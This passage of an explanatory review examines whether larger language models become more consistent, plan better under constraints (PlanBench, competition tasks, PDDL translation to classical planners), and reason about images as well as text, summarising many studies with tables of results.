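Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, argue that the measure itself can create this trend. In the multiple-choice tests, it counts almost all of a question's error as variance whenever the model's most common answer is correct. They invented some sets of nine answers to a question with three options, and scored them with the original study's software:

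| How the nine answers are divided | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight correct, one wrong | 1.000 |
| Four correct, three for one wrong option and two for the other | 0.997 |
| Three for each option | 0.940 |
| One correct, eight for the same wrong option | 0.125 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the worst possible coherence score, slightly worse than a model that answers at random, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine looks very coherent.

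Over a whole test, error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual one, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose a small model answers ten questions nine times each. On five questions it always gives the same wrong answer, and on the other five it is right seven times out of nine. It gives 55 wrong answers, of which 10 differ from its usual answer, so its error-incoherence is about 18%. A larger model always gets four of the first five questions right, still gives the same wrong answer to the fifth every time, and gives one wrong answer to each of the last five. It gives 14 wrong answers, of which 5 differ from its usual answer, so its error-incoherence is about 36%. The larger model's error-incoherence is twice as high, even though it gives half as many answers that differ from its usual one.

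Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original study's data for the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. These were the spread of a model's answers, how often two attempts disagree, how often an attempt differs from the most common answer, and how often the model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the questions, all four were lower for the largest model in each family than for the smallest. A second test, of graduate-level science questions, gave the same result.

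The original finding is therefore true in a narrow sense, because random slips can make up a larger share of the few errors that remain. It does not show that larger models behave more erratically, and on these questions they became more consistent. Graham and colleagues did not re-examine the experiment with small Transformers, but variance also fell with size in that experiment, though more slowly than bias. The longer runs in Sinha's experiment would also require fewer random slips, although answering one question repeatedly is a different task from completing many steps in a row.

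### Time horizons of successive models

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured mostly on software engineering tasks. Unlike a count of the model's own steps, human working time does not grow when the model makes mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty.

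*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that this horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, with faster growth recently. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, lists 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

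Sinha and colleagues point out that task length can keep doubling even if per-step accuracy rises by less each time. By their formula, going from 100 to 200 steps requires accuracy to rise from 99.3% to 99.65%, and reaching 400 requires only 99.83%. METR's trend could therefore continue even if gains on short tests kept shrinking.

The trend comes from comparing generations of models, so it can't show how much of the growth came from added parameters. The harness alone can change how much a model's performance drops over many steps. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tested models on writing code for 3D scenes that unfold in stages. GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences, but its performance stayed fairly stable when it ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, lists as an open question whether reliability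 over many steps improves with scale, partly because it is hard to separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

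## Does size help a model plan under constraints?

In a planning task, the model has to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and each action changes which others are possible. Keeping a running total requires no planning, because the task specifies what to do at every turn.

### A delivery in three actions

A planning task has a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. The state is a list of facts. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the action is possible, and effects, the facts it changes. Suppose a truck and a parcel are in Leeds, a road connects Leeds with York, and the goal is to have the parcel in York.

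| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Load the parcel | Truck and parcel are in the same city | The parcel is in the truck |
| Drive to the other city | A road connects the two cities | The truck is in the other city |
| Unload the parcel | The parcel is in the truck | The parcel is in the truck's city |

Loading the parcel, driving it to York and unloading it, in that order, reaches the goal. If the truck drives to York first, it can't load the parcel, which is still in Leeds.

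This world has six states, since the truck can be in two places and the parcel in three. With ten parcels, three trucks and ten cities, each parcel can be in any of 13 places and each truck in any of ten. That makes 13^10 × 10^3, or about 138 trillion states, although the written description is only a few dozen lines longer.

Researchers usually write planning tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation with one file for the rules and another for the objects, starting state and goal. A classical planner is a program that reads these files and searches for a plan.

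Explicit rules also let a program check any proposed plan. The checker in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) first confirms that every line is a properly written action. It then applies the actions in order, gives the plan no credit if any precondition fails, and finally tests whether the goal holds. Comparing plans with a reference solution would be far less fair, because most tasks have many valid plans. In *ARBOR* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a standard set of planning tasks and found that 57% of its answers were valid plans but only 27.5% matched the reference.

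Obfuscation tests whether a model relies on the meanings of words. It replaces every meaningful name with a random string, so "drive truck Leeds York" might become "qzt v4 m81 kp". The rules and the solution keep the same structure, and a classical planner does equally well on both versions. A language model that had only learned that loading usually comes before driving would lose its main clue.

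### The case against language models as planners

For several years, the evidence suggested that language models could not plan. The most widely used test was PlanBench, which Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues published in 2023. Its best-known domain (a set of rules shared by many tasks) is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time to rebuild stacks in a required order. These tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 moves, but the models of the time could not solve them reliably and failed almost completely on obfuscated versions.

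Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher who worked on PlanBench, and his colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that language models cannot plan but can help with planning. They believe the models produce fluent plans by matching patterns in text, not by working out what each action makes possible. They proposed having language models suggest candidate plans and supply missing knowledge, while separate programs check the suggestions and return the errors.

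Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a computational version of the objection in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*. The computation in one pass through a Transformer grows with the square of the text's length, while the number of states in a planning problem grows exponentially with the problem's size. A longer chain of thought lets the model try more candidate plans but doesn't shrink the space it has to search.

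*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises evaluations by Valmeekam's group that ran from GPT-3 to early reasoning models like OpenAI's o1. Neither larger models nor better reasoning made planning reliable. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) compared a wide range of models with Fast Downward, a classical planner. The models did well on simple tasks but struggled when they had to manage resources precisely or keep track of a changing state.

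### Language models against competition winners

That verdict no longer holds for the strongest models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Many are far larger than PlanBench's tasks, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each language model had one attempt per task and could not use tools. The prompt contained the PDDL files, solved examples from two other domains and a list of common mistakes. A program checked every plan. The three classical planners used for comparison had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

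| System | Standard tasks solved (of 360) | Obfuscated tasks solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

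Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu could be due to chance, and a user who chose the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks. But Gemini did about as well as competition winners on new tasks, most of them too large for earlier models, and this is strong evidence against the claim that language models cannot plan. Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729.

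The totals hide large differences between domains. The last column shows whether Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning identified the obfuscated domain.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | Recognised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (rebuild stacks of blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | No |
| Floortile (robots paint a floor pattern) | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
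| Miconic (take passengers to their floors) | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers (coordinate planetary vehicles) | 31 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Sokoban (push boxes onto targets) | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Spanner (collect tools and tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | No |
| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |

Obfuscation cannot hide a domain's structure, so a model may still recognise a box-pushing puzzle as Sokoban and recall strategies from its training data. If such recall explained Gemini 3.1 Pro's obfuscated scores, the model should have lost a smaller share of tasks in the domains it recognised. It lost seven of 104 in those domains and seven of 141 in the others, so such recall does not seem to explain the result. Meaningful names still helped most models. DeepSeek-R1 lost 41% of its solved tasks to obfuscation and GPT-5 lost 26%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6% and often wrote much more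 reasoning when the names were meaningless.

Language models did best in domains with repetitive patterns of actions, such as making one sandwich after another. In Blocksworld, Gemini usually put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This method always works and needs almost no search, however many states the problem has. That weakens the argument that the number of states makes direct planning infeasible.

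Rovers and Sokoban offer no such easy method. In Rovers, several vehicles have to share the work, and in Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. The best language model solved 16 of the 45 Rovers tasks, while LAMA solved 34. In Sokoban, the best language-model score was 15, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu.

The comparison of solved tasks also leaves out the computing resources used. The classical planners run on a single processor core and usually finish within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time, even when they solve as many tasks. Corrêa and colleagues also accepted any valid plan. Classical planners remain well ahead at finding the shortest plan, which is harder.

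None of this measures the effect of parameter count, because the GPT models are successive generations of undisclosed size. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's increase from 20 tasks to 205 probably came from training it specifically on problems that require reasoning. The scores are consistent with that explanation, but they did not test it by comparing a reasoning model with the same model before that training.

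### Three sizes of one model family

A comparison within the Qwen3 family gives better evidence on size. Li and colleagues ran models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters on 1,664 PlanBench questions, three times each, with reasoning switched on. They also gave the models logic-grid puzzles, which involve working out who lives in which house, and the 24 Game, which involves combining four numbers to make 24. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

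| Task | 1.7 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid plans on PlanBench | 2.6 | 25.6 | 57.1 |
| Logic-grid puzzles | 49.0 | 70.2 | 75.4 |
| 24 Game | 80.8 | 78.0 | 78.8 |

Model size affected planning far more than the other two tasks, and the second increase in size raised the planning score by more points than the first. Hardly any planning attempts reached the 16,000-token limit, so the limit does not explain the smaller models' failures. If a plan has ten steps and errors are independent, the three planning scores correspond to per-step accuracies of 69%, 87% and 95%.

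Fewer impossible steps in the reasoning explain at most part of the improvement. On a sample of questions from all three tasks, Li and colleagues counted how often a model derived something that its earlier results ruled out. The rate fell between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters but was no lower at 32 billion, even though the share of valid plans more than doubled. When they studied the 8-billion-parameter model more closely, they found that its own checks rarely caught such steps, which then ended up in the plan.

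The models also differ in how they learned to reason. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the two smaller models learned by imitating Qwen's flagship models, while the 32-billion-parameter model is itself a flagship. Some of its advantage may therefore come from training rather than size.

Since reasoning was on in every run, these results can't show whether size would help as much without it. No published study appears to vary both size and reasoning within one model family and score whole plans. Huang and colleagues come closest. They tested Qwen3.5 models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters and several models from other families, but their 1,040 questions cover parts of planning rather than whole plans. They found that two separate abilities explained the pattern of right and wrong answers better than one general planning ability.

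One ability is local, such as knowing which actions are possible now, what an action changes, or where a faulty plan first goes wrong. The other concerns everything that could ever happen, such as whether a fact can become true at all, or what every successful plan must achieve on the way. In the delivery example, "Can the truck unload now?" is a local question, while "Could the parcel ever reach Hull?" requires an overview of all possible journeys. The formula that fitted best multiplies two probabilities:

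chance of a correct answer = σ(a₁ − d₁) × σ(a₂ − d₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the model's two abilities, d₁ and d₂ are the question's difficulty for each, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Because the terms multiply, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 95% chance on the local part and a 20% chance on the other part answers correctly only 19% of the time.

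Larger models were much stronger in the local ability (a fitted effect of 4.34) but hardly stronger in the other (0.07). Reasoning also helped only the local ability (1.81, against −0.39 for the other). Huang and colleagues caution that these are not causal estimates, because the calculation pools different model families and conditions. Some questions testing the other ability were also so hard that nearly every model failed them, which makes any improvement difficult to see. No model tested had more than 27 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for models like Gemini 3.1 Pro.

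A follow-up experiment shows more clearly where the second ability fails. The 27-billion-parameter model correctly answered 55% of questions about whether a fact could ever become true. When the prompt included a complete, verified list of the facts that could, its score rose to 70%. A partial list misled the model and lowered its score to 37%.

### Meeting every constraint at once

Everyday plans also have to respect budgets, opening hours and personal preferences. Someone planning a weekend away may want to spend under 600 euros, stay in a hotel that accepts dogs, arrive before check-in closes and never eat at the same restaurant twice. TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark by Xie and colleagues, tests language models on such requests. It measures both how many individual constraints the plans satisfy and how many plans satisfy all of them.

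These two figures can be far apart because small error rates compound in a task with many parts. Travel constraints also interact, so correcting one mistake can introduce another. For example, switching to a hotel that accepts dogs may push the trip over budget. TravelPlanner's first results compared separately developed models, so they are weak evidence about the effect of size, but they illustrate why a high score on individual constraints is a poor guide to whether a plan is usable.

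Planning requires finding options as well as judging them. When Huang and colleagues asked models with reasoning whether a given action could ever become possible, they were right 63% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. When the models had to name an impossible action themselves, they were right only 3% of the time. A test that lists the possible hotels and asks which one fits the budget may therefore make a model look like a much better planner than it is.

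### Leaving the search to a planner

A language model can avoid the search by translating the problem into PDDL and passing it to a classical planner. The translation grows more slowly than the search. In a delivery problem, the number of possible facts about where each parcel is grows with the number of parcels times the number of places, while the number of states grows exponentially with the number of parcels.

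For small problems, a strong model gains little from translating the task into PDDL. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of tasks from four PlanBench datasets whether it planned directly or used a translation-based system. The smaller GPT-5 mini improved from 77% to 92% with translation.

On larger problems, even Gemini 3 Flash did much better when it translated the problem than when it planned directly. Jiang, Huang and colleagues tested it and two other models on Blocksworld tasks with 5 to 100 blocks. By 30 blocks, all three solved 20% or fewer when they planned directly. When it translated, Gemini 3 Flash solved 100% at sizes up to 100 blocks. Qwen2.5-Coder, with 32 billion parameters and no reasoning training, stayed above 70% up to 80 blocks but fell to 30% at 100. Its score returned to 100% when it translated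 one sentence at a time, so it could translate individual facts but made mistakes when given a long list of them.

The failure at 30 blocks is hard to reconcile with Corrêa's results, in which Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 of 45 Blocksworld tasks drawn from a range of up to 477 blocks. Pro may be stronger than Flash. The prompts may also matter, since Corrêa's described the starting state and goal in PDDL, while Jiang and Huang's team described them in English. Neither study separates these explanations, but together they show that it would be misleading to give a single problem size at which language models stop being able to plan.

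A small model can compete with much larger ones by translating tasks into the planning language PDDL and leaving the planning to a separate program. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write PDDL and paired it with the planner Fast Downward. If the planner could not use a file, the model received the error message and tried to repair the file. This system solved 87% of 600 obfuscated PlanBench tasks. Among models that planned directly, GLM-5 solved 82%, Claude 4.6 61%, DeepSeek-R1 43% and GPT-5.2 6%. On logistics tasks, the system solved 78%, compared with 57% for DeepSeek-R1, the best direct planner, and 23% for GLM-5.

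The researchers point out that the comparison is uneven because only their system had a planner to search for solutions. GPT-5.2's 6% is surprisingly low, given that GPT-5 solved 12 of Corrêa's 45 obfuscated Blocksworld tasks, which were generally much larger. The two studies may have used different reasoning settings.

Specialised training accounted for most of the small model's success. Fast Downward could find a plan for only 10% of the readable files Llama wrote before the training, but for 80% afterwards. The repair step added less than one percentage point. A 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI reached only 38% after the same training and repair, so more parameters did not guarantee a better translator. These figures may somewhat overstate translation quality, because the planner may easily find a plan for the wrong problem if a translation leaves out one of the user's constraints.

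General-purpose models can make such errors too. Huang and colleagues had the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 write programs to work out which facts could ever become true. Its accuracy was 35%, compared with 57% when it reasoned in words, mostly because the programs described the problem incorrectly. Whenever a program listed the possibilities correctly, the model's final answer was right.

A short request such as "There are 10,000 blocks, and all the even-numbered ones are in one stack" takes tens of thousands of lines to write in PDDL. Jiang, Huang and colleagues found that direct planning failed almost entirely on such requests, and that ordinary translation into PDDL often got worse as the problems grew. Having the model write a short Python program that generates the PDDL file worked better in nearly every domain, and the strongest models made no errors with this method at any size in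 the main test. In the most complex tasks, ordinary translation used up to almost four times as many reasoning tokens as the Python method.

Finding a plan is still hard even when the translation is correct. On the largest tasks in these tests, the planner often ran out of time or crashed, so Jiang, Huang and colleagues counted a translation as a success if it matched the correct problem file. Their 100% at 100 blocks therefore means that Gemini described every problem correctly, but a user might not always have received a plan. Even the classical planner Scorpion Maidu found plans for only 29 of Corrêa's 45 Blocksworld tasks within half an hour.

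## Do larger models reason about images as well as about text?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers usually build one by attaching an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers, to an existing language model. If the model misreads a picture, the encoder may have dropped the relevant detail, or the language model may have received it and failed to use it. Enlarging the language model can help only in the second case.

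### From pixels to visual tokens

The encoder divides an image into small squares called patches and produces a list of numbers for each. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14, gives 256 lists. A small network called the projector converts them into the form the language model uses for words. These converted lists, called visual tokens, enter the language model ahead of the question. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that each token in most current models can draw only on the tokens before it. The visual tokens therefore can't adapt to the question, so they have to carry any detail a later question might need.

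The whole model can be written as

answer = G(V(image), question)

where V is the encoder with its projector, and G is the language model. Suppose V produces the same numbers for a photograph of a closed door and one of a door that is slightly open. G then receives identical input in both cases, so it has the same chance of answering "closed" to each. Over many such pairs it will be right half the time, however many parameters it has. Exact matches are rare in practice, but the same problem arises when the numbers differ too little for G to tell the images apart reliably. A larger G may guess better from context, for example that a blurred red octagon at a junction says "stop". That helps with typical images and fails on unusual ones.

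### Lost detail or unused detail

Tong and colleagues argued in 2024 that the image encoder was a source of errors. They collected pairs of images that people can easily tell apart but that CLIP, the most common encoder at the time, turns into nearly the same numbers. Models built on CLIP often gave wrong answers about the differences. Some researchers proposed combining several encoders to address the problem.

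Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, tested the encoder and the full model separately. They joined each of four encoders, unchanged, to the same language model, Vicuna. In one task, the model receives an image with one dot and another with four, and has to identify which of the four marks the same point as the first. To read the answer directly from the encoder, they compared its numbers for the patch under the first dot with those for the patches under the other four and picked the closest match. They then asked the full model the same question in words, once with the images and once with a blank image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with CLIP as the encoder.

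| Task | Encoder read directly | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point in two views of one scene | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Match the same part of two similar objects | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Match parts with the same use, such as handles | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| Say which of two objects is closer | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| Match paintings by style | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 |
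| Find the odd object out | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 |

Guessing would score 25% on the first three tasks, 50% on the next two, and 25% to 33% on the last. The full model did worse than its encoder on every task, and on most tasks it did about as well without the picture. DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, gave the best results on five of the six tasks when read directly, but the full model built on it was not the best on any task.

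The comparison somewhat favours the encoder, because the researchers built the right method into the direct reading, while the full model had to work out from the prompt what to compare. For the distance task, they also trained an extra network to estimate depth. Fu and colleagues therefore tried to trace the information through the full model. Direct readings of the visual tokens still worked in most of the language model's layers, so the detail had survived. Tuning the prompt on 1,000 examples of a task barely helped. They then gave the encoder, the projector and the language model equal amounts of extra training in turn, on 5,000 examples of each task. Training the language model helped most on nearly every task.

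*Vision language models are blind* (2024) had reached a similar conclusion with simpler images. Models often failed to identify whether two circles overlapped when the gap between them was small, but a simple classifier could determine this from the image encoder's output.

Veikherman and colleagues estimated how common each kind of failure is in ordinary photographs. They asked two models of about 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, about the colour, material or shape of an object. For a question about a yellow car, they checked whether the visual tokens covering the car pointed more strongly to "yellow" than to other colours, using a small classifier that combined evidence from all the language model's layers. When the models answered wrongly, evidence for the right answer was present in an estimated 84% of cases for LLaVA and 70% for Qwen. Allowing for the classifier's mistakes,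 they put the minimum at 77.5% and 61%.

Increasing the models' attention to the relevant object corrected errors twice as often when the classifier had found the evidence as when it hadn't. Liu et al. (*Seeing but Not Believing*, 2026) also raised accuracy in four model families, without any training, by highlighting the parts of the image that held the evidence.

Unused detail was thus the larger problem in these tests, but Veikherman estimates that 30% of Qwen's errors involved evidence that had never reached the visual tokens. A better language model could only guess the answer in those cases. Colours and materials are easier to encode than small gaps or fine print. In Fu's tests, matching handles using CLIP's own output was barely more accurate than guessing. When the encoder of another model, InternVL, could not easily solve a task, the full model did not make up for this.

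A language model can make up for some weaknesses in the encoder. An encoder normally combines information about each patch with information about its surroundings, so that a patch of grey skin can be identified as part of an elephant. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) found that when the visual tokens contained less of this context, the language model could largely restore it. The limit above still holds, because the model can work out context from the patches together but cannot recover a detail that is missing from all of them.

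Vision-language models may leave visual detail unused because they depend on words. A model can match two named objects by comparing their names, without comparing the pictures closely. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that models did much better with things that have names than with nameless shapes, even when their internal representations contained enough information about both. Teaching a model invented names for new shapes closed much of the gap.

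### A larger language model on the same encoder

None of these experiments varied the size of the language model. Endo and Yeung-Levy (2025) did so in *Downscaling Intelligence*. They joined Qwen3 language models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to the same SigLIP encoder and trained all four on the same images and questions.

Scores on science questions and general questions about images fell only modestly with a smaller language model. Visual tasks suffered more, even though the image encoder was the same. Between the largest and smallest models, the score for locating a described object in an image fell by 48%, and the score for judging which images look alike fell by 38%. Across nearly all the tasks, size mattered most where the 8-billion-parameter model depended most on seeing the image.

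Endo and Yeung-Levy separated perception from reasoning by splitting the work between two models. The first extracted the information relevant to the question from the image as text, and the second answered from that text without access to the image. Shrinking only the first model from 8 billion to 0.6 billion parameters lowered accuracy by 15 points on tasks like those in its training and by 7 points on a separate benchmark. Shrinking only the second had a similar effect. An earlier study had paired a small first model with a much larger second one, on the assumption that perception needs far fewer parameters than reasoning.

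Larger language models can make better use of the same image encoder. Endo and Yeung-Levy suggest that each kind of visual question requires a different skill, and that a small model can learn fewer of them. Consistent with this, further training on the single task of describing images recovered some of the performance lost in the smaller models. Such training may therefore take fewer resources than adding parameters, at least at these sizes.

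Which part of a model a developer enlarges also matters. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for captions. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that enlarging the caption encoder did not steadily improve results on new classification tasks.

### The same problem in words and in pictures

A model may do badly on a visual question because the question would be hard even in text. Researchers can rule this out by asking the same question once in text and once with images. The modality gap is the accuracy with text minus the accuracy with images.

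Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *TokenSwap*, took questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and replaced words such as "cards" or "gas tank" with pictures of those things. Their 1,516 questions contain about 4.6 pictures each. They kept a question only if another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, could answer it from the original text but not with the replaced words removed, so a model should rarely be able to answer correctly without using the pictures. All 42 models they tested did worse with pictures, by 4 to 47 points. The table shows the Qwen3-VL family, including two reasoning models.

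| Qwen3-VL model | Text | Pictures | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 70.7 | 52.3 | 18.4 |
| 8 billion | 78.2 | 57.1 | 21.1 |
| 32 billion | 88.9 | 69.0 | 19.9 |
| 4 billion, reasoning | 88.9 | 78.0 | 10.9 |
| 8 billion, reasoning | 92.8 | 80.8 | 12.0 |

Larger models without reasoning training improved by about the same amount on the text and picture versions of the questions, so the gap did not narrow. The differences of one to three points between sizes could be due to chance. If we subtract from each score the 25% that a model would get by guessing, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models kept 60% of their text performance when the question contained pictures, and the largest kept 69%, a modest improvement for eight times as many parameters.

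Reasoning training made a bigger difference. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning model matched the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model on text and beat it by 9 points on images. Asking the ordinary models to reason step by step did not reliably narrow the gap between text and image scores. It widened the gap by about 3 points at 4 billion parameters and narrowed it by about as much at 8 billion.

Size did not consistently narrow the gap in other families either. In five of the seven families that Hua and colleagues tested at three or more sizes, the largest ordinary model had a wider gap than the smallest. This comparison is partly misleading, because a small model that scores close to 25% with pictures can't score much lower, which limits its gap. Across open models from different families, a tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gap only 2.8 points smaller, and the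 relationship was weak.

Some pictures may have been unclear. Two people shown individual pictures picked the intended concept from four options about 90% of the time. Nobody measured how well people answer whole questions with pictures. But Gemini 3 Flash lost only 4 points, or 8 on a version of the test that used a different model to select the questions, so unclear pictures are unlikely to explain most of a 20-point gap.

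Diagrams give a different picture of size. *SEAM* (2025) uses chess positions, chemical structures, music and networks, all of which have a standard written notation as well as a standard drawing. Hua and colleagues compiled its results for three families:

| Family and sizes | Smaller model: text | Smaller model: image | Larger model: text | Larger model: image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5, 8 and 78 billion | 32.4 | 33.7 | 44.8 | 41.4 |
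| InternVL3, 8 and 78 billion | 38.2 | 35.7 | 52.5 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 and 72 billion | 30.3 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 47.5 |

The larger models did better in both image and text form, but their scores rose more on text. In two of the families, the smaller model did slightly better with images than with text, while the larger one did better with text.

The gap can be much smaller when the image contains only the typed question. On a sample of 814 mathematics problems, *VisTIRA* (2026) found a gap of 2.2 points for Qwen3-VL with 2 billion parameters and 1.1 points with 4 billion. These gaps differ by about nine problems, too few to show a trend. GPT-5 had a gap of 6 points on a larger set. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), which also turned typed questions into images, concluded that larger models do not necessarily handle this change better.

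A model can correctly read a typed question shown as an image and still answer it less accurately than when given the same question as text. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that models wrote much shorter answers to questions shown as images, often skipping the calculation. Training a model on the image versions, paired with the reasoning it had written for the text versions, made its accuracy with images at least as high as its accuracy with text.

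Recognising an object in a picture may also leave too few layers for the rest of the task. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues argue in *Too Late to Recall* that recalling a fact about something in a picture takes two steps, first identifying it and then retrieving the fact. As with the two-part question about *The Magic Flute*, the layers that could supply the fact may already have run by the time the model has identified the object.

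### Who is doing what to whom

Besides recognising the objects in a picture, a model has to connect each property with the right object, which researchers call binding, and work out how the objects are related. Otherwise it cannot tell a red cube on a blue ball from a blue cube on a red ball.

The best-known early test of reasoning about images was Winoground, from 2022. Each item has two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog", and the model has to match each caption to its image. A model that ignores word order can't tell the captions apart, and the models of the time did little better than chance.

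Other early tests were easier to pass without the image because they often made the wrong caption by swapping words automatically. A language model could reject a caption like "a table sitting on a cat" as implausible. SugarCrepe, from 2023, addressed this by using a language model to write wrong captions that sounded natural.

Newer studies still find that some answers depend too little on the image. One way to check is to change the picture so that the right answer changes. In a classic illusion, two lines of equal length look different because of the arrowheads at their ends. A model may have read about it often enough to answer "they are equal" from memory. If someone lengthens one of the lines, a model that is comparing them should change its answer. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found that many models kept the same answer in tests of this kind, so high scores on the original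 illusions can be misleading.

Testing a model with a blank image shows how much its score depends on the picture. On Fu's distance task, which tests a spatial relation, the full model with CLIP scored 62.3%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. It scored 61.8% with a blank image, so the picture contributed half a percentage point.

Part of the binding problem may come from how models store properties. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* identified the internal directions that represent concepts such as "red" in Qwen, InternVL and Gemma models. Shifting a model's internal state along these directions could make it describe a red flower as blue. Certain kinds of error were more common when the directions for two concepts overlapped more. This resembles the interference in the toy model of superposition, where wider networks have less overlap. Greater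 width might therefore reduce binding errors too, though the correlation alone does not show that it would.

### Combinations and concepts that are rare in training

Even huge collections of training images lack some combinations of objects and properties, which makes binding harder to learn. Uselis and colleagues point out that phrases like "melted apple" are rare or absent in LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images. They trained networks on simple images to test whether more data would make up for missing combinations.

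Each image had two labelled properties, such as colour and shape, and the network had to name both. With three values of each property, there are nine combinations. When the researchers trained the network on six of these, its accuracy was close to 100% on those six but often far lower on the other three. For handwritten digits in different colours, accuracy at naming the digit was about 78 percentage points lower on the unfamiliar combinations.

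A second experiment used only three of the nine combinations for training, but four times as many images. Accuracy still fell by 60% to 80% on the unseen combinations. With three combinations, each shape appears in a single colour, so a network can get every training image right by looking only at colour. More images of the same three combinations would not correct this.

Training on more varied combinations of features, such as colour and shape, helped. In larger experiments, networks that had seen under 10% of the possible combinations did no better than guessing on the rest. Accuracy on new combinations rose to between 60% and 80% when training covered 25% to 75% of the possible combinations, and exceeded 90% on most datasets with broader coverage. By then, the networks had begun to represent an image roughly as the sum of one list of numbers for its colour and another for its shape. Uselis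 and colleagues prove that if this holds exactly, a network needs to see each colour and each shape in only two combinations to handle the rest. With ten colours and ten shapes, it could learn from 20 combinations and handle the other 80.

These experiments varied the data but used the same standard 50-layer network throughout, so they do not show whether a larger network would need fewer combinations. Large pretrained models such as CLIP and DINOv2 were still imperfect but did better than the networks trained from scratch. However, they had also trained on far more varied images.

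Even single concepts are hard to learn from few examples. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao and colleagues compared how well models recognised a concept with how often it had appeared in their training data. Accuracy followed a straight line against the logarithm of frequency:

accuracy ≈ c + s × log₁₀(number of examples)

Here c and s are fitted constants. If s were 10 points, going from 100 to 1,000 examples of an unusual bird would raise accuracy by 10 points, and the next 10 points would take another 9,000 examples. Average accuracy was much lower on concepts that never appeared in training than on those that did. The researchers left these unseen concepts out of the main analysis, but the trend remained when they were included.

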